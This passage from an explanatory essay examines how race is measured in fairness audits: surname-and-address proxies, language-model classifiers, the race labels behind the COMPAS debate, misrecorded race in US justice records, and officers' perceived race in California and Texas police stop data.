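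None of these methods involves seeing the person or asking them anything. Because the census tables come from people's own answers, BISG estimates how a person would classify their own race. Most people with the surname Reyes are Hispanic, so BISG would almost certainly classify Daniela Reyes, the invented New Jersey resident, as Hispanic. But a car dealer who meets her may see her as Black and quote her a higher rate for that reason. An audit of the dealer's loans using BISG would then count her treatment under the wrong group, even though BISG had correctly predicted her answer on the census form.

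### How wrong labels distort a gap

An auditor has to turn BISG's probabilities into a comparison between groups. *Thresholding* gives each person a single label, either the most likely group or a group whose probability exceeds a cutoff. *Weighting* counts someone with a 0.8 probability of being Black and a 0.2 probability of being White as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a White person.

Thresholding puts some people in the wrong racial group, which can shrink the measured gap. Suppose Black drivers pay an average premium of 120 and White drivers pay 100. If the people labelled Black are 80% Black and 20% White, their average is 116. If the people labelled White are 95% White and 5% Black, their average is 101. The auditor then finds a gap of 15 instead of 20. The difference of 5 is the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two error rates, 20% and 5%. Chasalow and colleagues prove that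 this rule holds within any one area, even if the auditor knows every probability exactly, as long as surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race there.

Across several areas the gap can grow instead, because a person's address affects both the label and the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows this with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The auditor knows only the addresses, so thresholding labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The first two lending rules below come from the paper, and the third is another invented case.

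| Lending rule | True gap in approvals (A minus B) | Gap by thresholding | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approve 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approve 80% of A and 60% of B in both neighbourhoods | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

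Under the first rule, the lender ignores race, and the gap comes entirely from where members of each group live. Thresholding exaggerates the gap because it labels the 30 members of B who got loans as A, and the 30 members of A who were refused as B. Weighting measures the gap correctly because applicants in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of a loan, whatever their race. Under the third rule, the lender treats neighbours differently by race, and both methods miss most of the gap. A proxy that relies heavily on address is therefore better at detecting inequality between places than discrimination between people on the same street. Surnames help to infer the race of individual neighbours, but many Black and White Americans share the same surnames.

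Chen and colleagues tested thresholding and weighting on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. The public data omit surnames, so the researchers inferred race from the census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Weighting misses gaps within a tract, and most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

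Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement tended to grow. Auditors can't find the best cutoff because that requires knowing people's race, which they use the proxy to estimate. The overstatement is relevant to the Ally case, in which Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee accused the regulator of "junk science". Earlier studies had found that BISG exaggerated gaps in lending, and Chen and colleagues think the link between address and income explains most of that.

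### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separated the effects of mixing and geography using 1,851,858 registered voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. Voters there report their race when they register. The researchers gave each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender, using quotes for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then used BIFSG to label each voter with their most likely race.

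Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% White. Of those labelled White, 86% had reported being White and 11% Black. To isolate the effect of this mixing, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and compared the proxy groups again. The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters, in dollars per month.

| Group | By reported race | Effect of mixing alone | By proxy race |
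|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

Mixing voters of different races under the same label would by itself have cut the Black–White gap by about a third, but the proxy gap was 29% larger than the true one. White voters in heavily Black ZIP codes were more likely to be labelled Black, and Black voters in heavily White ZIP codes were more likely to be labelled White. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the statewide share, BIFSG tended to overcount its Black voters by about 22. Since premiums also differed by ZIP code, the labels partly reflected local insurance prices.

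Even after Xin and colleagues controlled for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the Black–White gap was larger by proxy ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

These premiums were not what the voters paid. Two voters of the same age and gender in one ZIP code always had the same premium, so race could affect the price almost only through where people lived, as in the first lending rule above. An insurer that treated neighbours differently might produce the opposite error. Xin and colleagues cite a study of loan approvals in which the proxy understated the gaps. That study took race from images, which is closer to observed race than race taken from a form.

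Colorado's draft rule of September 2023 would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG and estimate racial differences in approvals and premiums, adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. If a difference was statistically significant and above a set size, insurers would have had to look for the data responsible. Errors in inferred race could therefore have triggered an unnecessary search or prevented a needed one. New York's looser 2024 guidance encourages insurers to test for unequal outcomes and lets them infer race by accepted statistical methods, without naming one.

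### Reporting a range or correcting the estimate

One response is to report the full range of gaps consistent with the data. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood above got loans, and the auditor knows only that 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. If all 50 loans went to group A, its approval rate was 71% and group B's was zero. If all 30 members of group B got loans, the other 20 loans went to group A, and the approval rates were 100% for B and 29% for A. The true gap could be anything from 71 points in A's favour to 71 points in B's.

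Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, showed how to calculate the narrowest range of values consistent with the data for several measures of fairness. They proved that one generally cannot calculate a single figure from proxies without strong extra assumptions. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as the proxies, every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Using surnames and areas smaller than counties might have narrowed them.

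Better proxies can settle some questions. Kallus and colleagues also studied an algorithm for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, and used patients' genetic variants as proxies for race. They showed that the algorithm correctly recommended a high dose less often for Asian patients than for others, but the comparison between Black and White patients remained unclear. Xin and colleagues report that Elzayn and colleagues likewise estimated a range when they studied racial disparities in tax audits.

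McCartan and colleagues instead get a single estimate by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Suppose two surnames are equally common in one area. People with the first have an 80% probability of being Black, and 70% of them are registered Democrats. People with the second have a 20% probability of being Black, and 40% of them are registered Democrats. Democratic registration rises 30 points as the probability of being Black rises 60 points, so a rise from 0% to 100% implies a gap of 50 points between Black people and everyone else. Weighting people by these probabilities would give a gap of only 18 points. Their method, BIRDiE, uses the same assumption with thousands of surnames at once.

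In the North Carolina voter file, the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated the gap at 24.1 points. BIRDiE used the same BISG probabilities and estimated it at 48.5 points, an error about 80% smaller.

McCartan and colleagues also applied the method to Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records, since the IRS does not ask taxpayers their race. They estimated that Black and Hispanic taxpayers claimed the home mortgage interest deduction much less often than White and Asian taxpayers, and that differences in home ownership alone could not explain the gap. Unlike the North Carolina estimates, these cannot be checked against reported race, so they depend more heavily on the assumption about surnames.

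BIRDiE's assumption fails when a decision-maker reacts to the name itself, as a manager who reads job applications on paper may do by rejecting a name that sounds Black. Weighting could work there if the auditor's proxy used everything the manager saw. If the manager meets the applicants and reacts to their appearance, weighting would tend to understate the gap, and BIRDiE's assumption is more plausible. An auditor therefore has to know at which step race affects the decision before choosing whether to use the probabilities in weighting or in BIRDiE.

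### Language models as race classifiers

Large language models can infer race without a surname table or a formula. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models a person's name and county and asked them to choose one racial category. The test used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. In Florida, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the voter's reported race 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for BISG, and identified 81.7% of Black voters, compared with 48.8% for BISG.

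Part of this lead comes from the models' access to first names, which BISG did not use. When Dasanaike gave Gemini only the surname and county, its accuracy in Florida fell to 76.0%, so first names account for half of its advantage. On the same inputs, four of the six models did worse than BISG. The equal group sizes also put BISG at a disadvantage, because it is more accurate for White voters, who are a much larger share of the real electorate.

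In North Carolina, BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and more than 65% in the richest. Its error rate for Black voters rose by 3.7 percentage points for every $10,000 of neighbourhood income, because it gives Black voters who live among White neighbours a low probability of being Black. In an audit of lending, this would classify many better-off Black applicants as White and make Black applicants as a group look poorer than they are. Gemini's errors for Black voters were not significantly related to income, although the p-value of 0.06 was close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. Both methods became less accurate for Hispanic voters as income rose.

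Thresholding remains a problem even with more accurate labels, because the models gave each voter a single category. Extra information can also introduce a new bias. In a smaller Florida sample, adding the voter's party to Gemini's input raised its accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7%. But a comparison of Black and White voters' party choices based on those labels would use groups defined partly by party.

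Dasanaike measured the models' accuracy against self-classified race, as marked by voters on their registration forms. The models learned to link names with groups from books, news and other text, in which writers often describe someone else's ethnicity. The models' labels may therefore partly reflect the ethnicity other people infer from a name.

A label that is wrong about a person's race can still be useful in some audits if it matches what other people assume. Suppose a Black woman named Emily Miller applies for a job, and the recruiter assumes from her name that she is White. A model that labels her White contradicts the voter file but matches the recruiter's belief. An audit of name-based discrimination needs the race the recruiter assumed, while an audit of unequal schooling or wealth needs her actual race. Dasanaike checked the models' labels against voter files, census totals and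 other official records, but not against the impressions of people who had read the names.

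## Race in criminal records and the COMPAS risk score

Most criminal justice files have a race column, so auditors usually don't need to infer race from surnames. The best-known audit in algorithmic fairness used such a column to examine COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer the program's questionnaire. The software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, which the county uses mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

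In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of people screened in 2013 and 2014 with their later arrests. They explain in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that they treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| Race in the file | People with no new arrest | Flagged by COMPAS (false positive rate) | All people flagged | Share of them with a new arrest |
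|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,795 | 805 (44.8%) | 2,174 | 63% |
| White | 1,488 | 349 (23.5%) | 854 | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the false positive rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the right measure was the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who are later arrested again, and that this was about the same for both groups. Hamilton (2019) points out in *The Biased Algorithm* that the dispute came from this choice of measure.

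Both calculations are correct, and simple arithmetic connects them:

False positive rate = (people with a new arrest ÷ people without one) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags) × share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were arrested again, so the first term is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. The second term depends only on the positive predictive value. Even if the second and third terms had been equal for both groups, the Black false positive rate would have been 1.6 times the White rate. A tool that passes Northpointe's test can therefore easily fail ProPublica's when arrest rates differ.

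*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the positive predictive values but had little effect on the false positive rates, which depend only on people without a new arrest. Researchers have examined the race column much less, although both sides' calculations rely on it.

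### Where the race labels came from

ProPublica used race classifications from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which labelled people Black, White, Hispanic, Asian or Native American, and marked 343 people as "Other". Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the county assigned these labels, but he did not know. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies incarceration in Wisconsin, told them that the race recorded for a person can change between records, even within a single jurisdiction.

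Later evidence from Broward suggests that officers judged people's race themselves. In *Race and Prosecution in Broward County, Florida*, Dunlea, Kutateladze and colleagues (2022) studied the county prosecutor's cases from 2021 and reported that law enforcement recorded defendants' race, usually at arrest. They also found that the files undercounted Hispanic defendants, so they relabelled defendants as Hispanic if their surname was on a Census Bureau list of surnames for which at least 75% of bearers identify as Hispanic.

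The corrected column combines two definitions of race. It lists some people as Hispanic because an officer recorded them that way, and others because most people with their surname identify as Hispanic on the census. If a Broward officer had arrested Daniela Reyes, the invented New Jersey resident, and recorded her as Black, the correction would probably have moved her to the Hispanic group. That may match her census form better, but the column would no longer show how the officer saw her.

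The undercount matters most for research on Hispanic defendants. Hamilton used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants and found that COMPAS overestimated how often Hispanic defendants would reoffend. In ProPublica's statistical model, however, the odds of a medium or high score were about 35% lower for Hispanic defendants than for White defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history, charge and later arrests. These results are compatible, because a group can get lower scores than White defendants and still reoffend less often than the scores predict. But both results cover only people the sheriff's office labelled Hispanic, and Florida's justice records label only a minority of Hispanic defendants that way.

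### Why errors stay in the file

That last fact comes from *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024), the most detailed study of these labels. To learn how agencies record race, the researchers interviewed seven people who had worked with justice records and read five sets of official guidelines. These sources covered eight states but may not be typical, because the researchers chose them for convenience.

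The race label usually starts in the police incident report, where the arresting officer describes the suspect. The report then goes to the jail, the prosecutor and the court, which tend to treat it as the official account. They rarely send information back, so an officer's mistake can spread through several agencies.

Court staff have little reason to check the race label. Using race in court proceedings could violate civil rights law, so they do not consider the label relevant to their work or monitor its quality. Correcting it requires formal paperwork on top of their normal duties. Prosecutors may also be reluctant to contradict the incident report, because a defence lawyer could use the correction to argue that police had arrested the wrong person.

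Prisons have better reasons to record race accurately. Staff interview new inmates and consider gang membership, which often depends on race, when deciding where to house them. Prisons also run their own databases and can change an entry without going to court. Some of the police information may still carry over from the court file.

Many agencies could not record people's full answers even if they asked. Of the 23 state prison systems that Finlay and colleagues examined, only Michigan's recorded race and ethnicity separately, and five had no Hispanic category. Rodriguez (2021) writes in *Why Are Jails Still Failing to Accurately Track Race and Ethnicity?* that 40 states report race in their arrest records but only 15 report ethnicity. Rodriguez adds that officers who don't ask may classify light-skinned Latinos as White and darker-skinned Latinos as Black.

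### How often the labels disagree

Finlay and colleagues compared agencies' race labels in the Criminal Justice Administrative Records System (CJARS), a database of court and prison records, with census data on the same people. The Census Bureau replaced names with anonymous identifiers, which let the researchers link each person's justice records to the 2000 census, the 2010 census and a Social Security file. They excluded census answers that the Bureau had estimated, and answers from prisons and jails, where staff might have supplied the inmates' race.

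Most of the remaining answers came from the person or a relative. If the three sources disagreed, the researchers used the most common answer. They broke ties by choosing Hispanic when it appeared and otherwise generally favouring smaller groups over larger ones. The resulting label is close to self-classified race, but someone else in the household may have filled in the form.

The comparison covered about 1.5 million defendants in ten states and 493,000 prisoners in fourteen from 2000 to 2019. The agency's label differed from the census-based label for 17% of defendants and 10% of prisoners. The table shows how often agencies gave people in each group the matching label.

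| Census-based label | Matching label in court records | Matching label in prison records |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 97% |
| Black | 97% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 67% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 38% | 50% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28% | 24% |

More than half of the mismatches in court records were Hispanic defendants whom the courts had recorded as White. Fewer than 2% of defendants were Black people recorded as White or White people recorded as Black. Agencies tended to record a group more accurately where it made up more of the population, but Florida, which has a large Hispanic population, was an exception.

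Finlay and colleagues checked whether they had linked some records to the wrong people. Recorded sex matched in at least 98% of cases, which suggests that such errors were uncommon. They also checked Medicaid records, in which applicants or their families report race. Among people who had been in the justice system, these records matched the census-based labels about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for court records. The lower agreement in court records therefore probably has more to do with how courts get their race labels than with the people in the records.

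The study also could not include people without a Social Security or tax number, so it misses many undocumented immigrants, who are disproportionately Hispanic. Its rule for breaking ties increases the number of people classified as Hispanic. If someone ticked "Hispanic" on one census but not on the next, and there is no third source, the study classifies them as Hispanic and treats a court record that lists them as White as an error.

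A revised version appeared in June 2026 as a chapter in *Race, Ethnicity, and Economic Statistics for the 21st Century*, edited by Akee, Katz and Loewenstein (2026). The editors give the same figures, 17% and 10%, in their introduction.

About 16% of the defendants whom courts recorded as White were Hispanic by the census-based label. If the same was true of the 1,488 White defendants without a new arrest in ProPublica's Broward data, about 238 of them were Hispanic. Removing them would narrow the gap between Black and White false positive rates the most if COMPAS had flagged none of them, and even then only from 21 percentage points to 17. The gap would disappear only if nearly half of the 1,488 were Hispanic and COMPAS had flagged none of that group. This kind of error is therefore unlikely to have much effect on ProPublica's comparison of Black and White defendants, but it could distort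 comparisons involving Hispanic defendants.

### Which way the errors push a gap

In a hypothetical county, 1,000 White and 200 Hispanic defendants do not reoffend. A risk tool wrongly flags 20% of the White defendants and 35% of the Hispanic defendants, a gap of 15 percentage points. If officers record half of the Hispanic defendants as White, the gap an auditor finds depends on which Hispanic defendants they misrecord.

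| Hispanic defendants recorded as White | False positive rate in the "White" column | False positive rate in the "Hispanic" column | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 35.0% | 15.0 points |
| A random half | 21.4% | 35.0% | 13.6 points |
| A half with a 25% rate, leaving a half with a 45% rate | 20.5% | 45.0% | 24.5 points |
| A half with a 45% rate, leaving a half with a 25% rate | 22.3% | 25.0% | 2.7 points |

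Random errors in recorded race narrow the gap slightly, as wrong labels can when race is inferred from a proxy. But officers' errors are unlikely to be random. If officers record lighter-skinned Hispanic people as White, and police arrest those people less often, they may have shorter criminal histories and the tool may flag fewer of them. The gap then widens to 24.5 points. The gap could instead nearly vanish if officers in heavily policed districts often skip the ethnicity field and the database fills in "White".

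Errors in recording race have also hidden a disparity in real data. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) studied child protection investigators in Michigan, who decide whether to recommend foster care. The investigators misclassified the race of 8% to 9% of Black and White children, compared with what families had reported to schools. These errors concealed about 24% of the *unwarranted disparity*, the difference in placement rates between Black and White children who faced the same risk of maltreatment at home.

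Rodriguez argues that counting Latinos as White hides disparities between Black and White people in the justice system. If Hispanic people are more likely than White people to be in prison, counting them as White raises the White imprisonment rate and makes the gap with Black people look smaller. The Miami Herald had the same concern about Florida's prisons and used surnames to look for Hispanic inmates recorded as White. It found at least 40,000, according to the Latin Times.

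The effect can go the other way at sentencing. Dunlea and colleagues found that convicted Hispanic defendants in Broward were less likely to get jail or prison sentences than similar White or Black defendants. Counting them as White would make White defendants' sentences look more lenient and exaggerate the gap with Black defendants. Auditors therefore can't assume that missing Hispanic labels always hide discrimination.

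Putting all Hispanic people in a single "Hispanic" category would create a different problem by hiding differences between Black and White Hispanics. A study of Miami-Dade County divided defendants from 2010 to 2015 into four groups: Black Hispanic, White Hispanic, Black non-Hispanic and White non-Hispanic. In WLRN's *New Study Finds Black Hispanics In Miami-Dade Face Harsher Consequences* (2018), the sociologist Marisa Omori, who co-wrote the study, says Black Hispanics were the most overrepresented group at every stage examined. Some of the "errors" in Florida's files are also partly correct, because a person can be both White and Hispanic, but a file that allows only one answer can't record both.

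### Correcting the imprisonment rates

Because states' racial data are incomplete, the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), which publishes the official prison statistics, adjusts the states' counts to match surveys in which prisoners report their own race. Finlay and colleagues adjusted the same counts differently. For example, they calculated that 8% of prisoners recorded as White in 2019 were Hispanic by the census-based label, and moved that share of the White count to the Hispanic count.

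For 2018, their method gave about 516,000 White prisoners instead of the official 430,500, and about 541,000 Black prisoners instead of 461,500. It raised the White imprisonment rate by 20% and the Black rate by 17%, but hardly changed the Hispanic rate. The rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives has averaged about 46% higher than the official figure since 2010, and by the late 2010s it roughly equalled the Black rate.

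The White and Black rates rose by similar proportions, so the ratio between them fell by only about 2%. An auditor interested in that ratio would reach almost the same conclusion with or without the correction. The correction matters far more for American Indians, whose rate rose much more than the White rate.

Most of the additional White and Black prisoners seem to come from how multiracial people are classified. In the 2016 survey, 11.3% of state prisoners reported two or more races, up from 3.3% in 2004. BJS does not publish a count for this group, so as the group grew, the adjusted White and Black counts shrank. In the census-based data, only 0.4% of prisoners were multiracial or of some other race.

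Finlay and colleagues think the survey-based figures are implausible. If the figures were right, people in this remaining category would have by far the highest imprisonment rate of any group, even though their education, employment and income are closer to those of White and Hispanic adults than to those of Black adults. The survey also covered only 364 of about 2,000 prisons, and 30% of the inmates selected did not respond.

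These are good reasons to distrust the official figures, but they do not show that the new ones are correct. For example, a prisoner may have told an interviewer in 2016 that he was Black and American Indian, although his mother ticked only "Black" for him on the 2000 census form when he was a child. BJS would leave him out of the Black count, and Finlay and colleagues would include him. The two sets of figures therefore differ partly because different people answered the question at different times.

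### Does prison change a person's race?

Records of a person's race can disagree because of a recording error or because two people saw it differently. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner propose another explanation, that incarceration itself changes how people are classified. Their 2012 study used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which interviews the same people repeatedly over many years. Finlay and colleagues describe it as seminal work showing that racial identity can change over a person's life and respond to social experience. They also mention a possible mechanism from *labelling theory*, which holds that people treated as criminals may come to see themselves in terms of what society associates with crime. Experiments have also found that words about crime make people think of Black faces, so an observer who knows about someone's prison record might be more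 likely to see that person as Black.

Kramer, DeFina and Hannon object that the apparent changes are measurement error. Random mistakes can produce a pattern that looks just like an effect of prison, even though they should affect former prisoners and everyone else equally.

Suppose a survey follows 8,000 White men and 2,000 Black men, and nobody's race changes. At each interview, the interviewer classifies each man as White or Black and gets a random 5% of them wrong. Between two interviews, 5% of the White men and 20% of the Black men go to prison.

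At the first interview, 7,700 men are recorded as White, but 100 of them are actually Black. Of these 7,700, 400 go to prison: 380 White men and 20 Black men. At the second interview, 19 of the White men are wrongly recorded as Black and 19 of the Black men are correctly recorded as Black. So 38 of the 400 former prisoners, or 9.5%, seem to have changed from White to Black. Among the 7,300 men who stayed out of prison, the same error rates produce an apparent change of 6.0%. The difference arises because the first interviewer had misrecorded a larger share of the men who went to prison, but it makes prison appear to have increased men's chances of being seen as Black.

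A researcher can test for this by limiting the sample to men whom interviewers recorded as White at two interviews before prison. In the example, this removes nearly all the earlier mistakes, and the two rates become 5.2% and 5.1%. If real data still showed a clear difference, random error would be a poor explanation.

A defender of Saperstein and Penner can also reply that the objection assumes each person has a true race, which interviewers get right or wrong. But a researcher who wants to know how others see someone is studying the interviewer's impression itself. An interviewer who sees the same man as White before prison and Black afterwards might be responding to his clothes, his address or what he says about his past, and police officers and employers might respond to the same things.

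The two views lead to different audits. If changes in a person's label are random errors, an auditor should combine the records and use the most common label, as Finlay and colleagues did with agencies' labels at each stage of the justice system. If prison changes how people are seen, combining the records would erase a real change. Using everyone's latest label would be worse, because it would move some people with prison records from the White group to the Black group. A tool that gives higher scores for past convictions would then seem harsher toward Black defendants, partly because those convictions had affected who was labeled Black.

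An auditor can avoid this by using the label recorded just before the decision under study and then repeating the analysis with the earliest label on file. If the results are similar, the dispute makes little difference to that audit. If they differ, the auditor should report both.

### When the institution's own label is the right one

Finlay and colleagues treat self-reported race as the standard, in line with federal guidance. This is right for imprisonment rates, as it is for disease rates, because their denominators are population figures from the census.

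Using self-reported race is less clearly right for studying how officials treat people. Axios' *Perception of Latinos' race impacts crime sentences, study finds* (2023) reports research showing that Latinos whom the justice system perceived as White were much less likely to serve prison time. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had replaced those perceptions with people's own answers. In the invented county, the gap of 24.5 points correctly measures how the tool treats people whom officers see as Hispanic, though not people who call themselves Hispanic. It may be the more useful figure if police behaviour produced the criminal histories that the tool relies on.

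The race label in a record is most useful when the person who wrote it also made the decision being audited. An arresting officer's entry is reasonable evidence of how that officer saw the suspect's race when choosing a charge, unless the officer had a reason to misreport it. Some police agencies have been accused of recording the wrong race to avoid scrutiny for racial profiling. The entry is weaker evidence of how a judge perceives the defendant's race, because the judge sees the defendant in person months later and may disagree with the officer.

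COMPAS calculates scores from defendants' answers to a questionnaire, not from their appearance. Race can still affect the results through police decisions about whom to arrest, both before the score, when arrests create a criminal history, and afterwards, when ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. The sheriff's race label is a defensible choice for studying these decisions if it records how local officers saw people, although a long criminal history reflects the judgements of many officers and the file has only one label per person. If an auditor wants to know whether unequal schooling or poverty led to higher scores, self-reported race would usually be better. The Broward file does not show whether its race column contains officers' perceptions or people's own answers, so ProPublica's result applies to people whom the sheriff's office classified as Black or White.

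## Police stops and face recognition

Hanna and colleagues suggest using observed race, which is judged from appearance, to study racial profiling because officers act on what they see. Face recognition software also relies on appearance, since its only input is an image.

### Asking officers what they saw

California put this reasoning into law. Under the Racial and Identity Profiling Act of 2015 (RIPA), officers must report how they perceived the race, gender, age and several other characteristics of everyone they stop. They choose one or more of seven racial and ethnic groups, and the regulations forbid them to ask the person which groups apply. The *Annual Report 2026* (2026) of the RIPA Board, the state's advisory board on profiling, gives the same reason for recording perceptions.

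In 2024, 533 agencies reported about 5.1 million stops. The table compares them with California's population in 2023.

| Group | Share of residents | Share of stops, as officers perceived them | Difference from population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.3% | 12.1% | +128% |
| Hispanic | 35.9% | 43.3% | +21% |
| White | 32.6% | 31.3% | −4% |
| Asian | 12.2% | 5.9% | −52% |
| Multiracial | 5.2% | 1.2% | −76% |

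The figures for 2025 are similar. In a July draft of the RIPA Board's *2027 Annual RIPA Report* (2026), the number of stops rises to about 5.5 million, and officers stopped people they perceived as Black 132% more often than their population share would predict. Comparisons with the early years of the programme are harder, because California phased in the reporting from 2018 and extended it to all agencies only in 2023, as Lofstrom, Martin and Susanto (2026) note in *Have Racial Disparities in Law Enforcement Stops Narrowed?*

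The last row of the table is probably poor evidence of how police treat multiracial people. Residents reported their own race on a survey, but officers recorded the race they perceived during stops, and an officer will often see someone with one Black and one White parent as simply Black. Such stops also inflate the Black figure, because they count as Black stops while the driver counts as a multiracial resident. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if officers saw every multiracial Californian as Black, the matching population share would be 10.5%, and the Black share of stops would still be about 15% higher. The calculation leaves out people who call themselves Hispanic on forms but whom an officer may see as Black, such as Daniela Reyes, the invented New Jersey resident.

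Officers complete the report after the stop, when they have talked to the driver and perhaps read the name on a licence. Their impression of the driver's race at that point is the right one for studying the decision to search the car. It is less suitable for studying the decision to pull the car over, which the officer may have made after a glance through the windscreen or without seeing the driver at all.

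When police in England and Wales search people, they record both the ethnicity those people give for themselves and the ethnicity the officer observes. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025) uses the self-defined answer where there is one and the officer's observation otherwise. In the year to March 2025, the self-defined answer was missing from 18% of about 529,000 searches, up from 4% in the year to March 2011. Some people decline to answer, as the law allows, and some officers don't ask. The missing share is larger for some specialised searches. London's Metropolitan Police had a stated ethnicity for only 54 of the 98 people it searched under one counter-terrorism power in the year to March 2026, according to StopWatch's *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*.

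Filling the gaps this way combines two definitions in one column, as the surname correction did in Broward County. The officers' list also has no "Mixed" option. Suppose police search 1,000 people who all define themselves as Mixed, but 180 of the records lack a self-defined answer. Those 180 people are counted as White, Black, Asian or Other, and the search rate for Mixed people is 18% too low. An auditor with access to both columns can avoid this by keeping them separate.

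### When officers record the wrong race

One weakness of officers' impressions as audit data is that they come from the people being audited. In November 2015 the Texas television station KXAN reported that state troopers had recorded large numbers of minority drivers, mostly Hispanic, as White. One ticket listed a driver with the surname Mendez as a White man. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that the director of the troopers' agency told lawmakers troopers could solve the problem by asking drivers their race. Within weeks, the agency required them to ask.

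Some of these entries may have been careless, but Luh (2022) argued in *Not so black and white* that some troopers deliberately recorded the wrong race to do better on the hit rate test, a common check for bias. The test compares how often searches of each group turn up contraband. If searches of Hispanic drivers succeed less often than searches of White drivers, officers may be searching Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence.

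Suppose a trooper searches 100 Hispanic drivers and finds contraband on 30, then searches 100 White drivers and finds it on 40. The hit rates are 30% and 40%, which suggests bias against Hispanic drivers. If the trooper records 15 of the failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of White drivers, the Hispanic rate becomes 30 out of 85 and the White rate 40 out of 115. Both are about 35%, so the hit rates no longer suggest bias.

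Luh looked for this pattern in all recorded highway searches in Texas from 2010 to 2015, inferring each driver's likely race from name and home ZIP code. Troopers were 9% more likely to record a probably Hispanic driver as White after a failed search than after a successful one, a difference of about two percentage points. Comparing failed with successful searches controls for many honest mistakes, since a driver's appearance should be no more ambiguous when a search finds nothing.

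This comparison doesn't rule out an innocent explanation. A successful search often leads to an arrest, and other officials then see the file, so a trooper may take more care with it. That would produce more errors after failed searches. Luh's results for individual troopers make this less convincing as a full explanation. The pattern varied widely between troopers, and those with more estimated bias against Hispanic drivers were also more likely to show bias against Black drivers. After the agency began requiring troopers to ask drivers their race, the recorded success rate for searches of Hispanic drivers fell by 10 percentage points among the most biased troopers relative to their unbiased colleagues.

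A trooper whose estimated bias was one standard deviation higher had a recorded success rate for Hispanics about 17% higher, which would raise the average of 34% to about 40%. The most biased troopers could therefore look better than fairer ones in an audit that uses the hit rate test.

Louisiana, like Texas, has suspicious race data. ProPublica found that the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, where 18% of residents were Hispanic in 2020, reported issuing six tickets to Hispanic people. Over the same period, police in neighbouring New Orleans issued about 7,000. The parish's figures don't show anyone's motive, but they can't be used to compare Hispanic and White drivers there.

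A drawback of the Texas remedy is that the file records the driver's self-reported race instead of the race the trooper perceived. California records the officer's perception, but this is very hard to check, because an officer who writes "White" for a driver named Mendez can say that it was an honest impression. A possible check would be to show body-camera footage to several people who don't know how the search ended, ask them to classify the driver's race, and see whether the officer's entries differ from theirs more often after failed searches.

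In consent searches in 2024, California officers found something 16.6% of the time when they perceived the person as Black and 24.2% of the time when they perceived the person as White, according to the RIPA Board. If some officers hid failed searches of Black people by recording the people as White, as Luh thinks Texas troopers did with Hispanic drivers, the true gap would be wider.

### Choosing a benchmark

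Measuring racial disparity in police stops requires a comparison group. Suppose Black people are 20% of a city's residents, 25% of the drivers on its roads and 30% of the people police stop. Their share of stops is 1.5 times their share of residents (30 / 20) but 1.2 times their share of drivers (30 / 25), even though both ratios use the same stops and the same race column.

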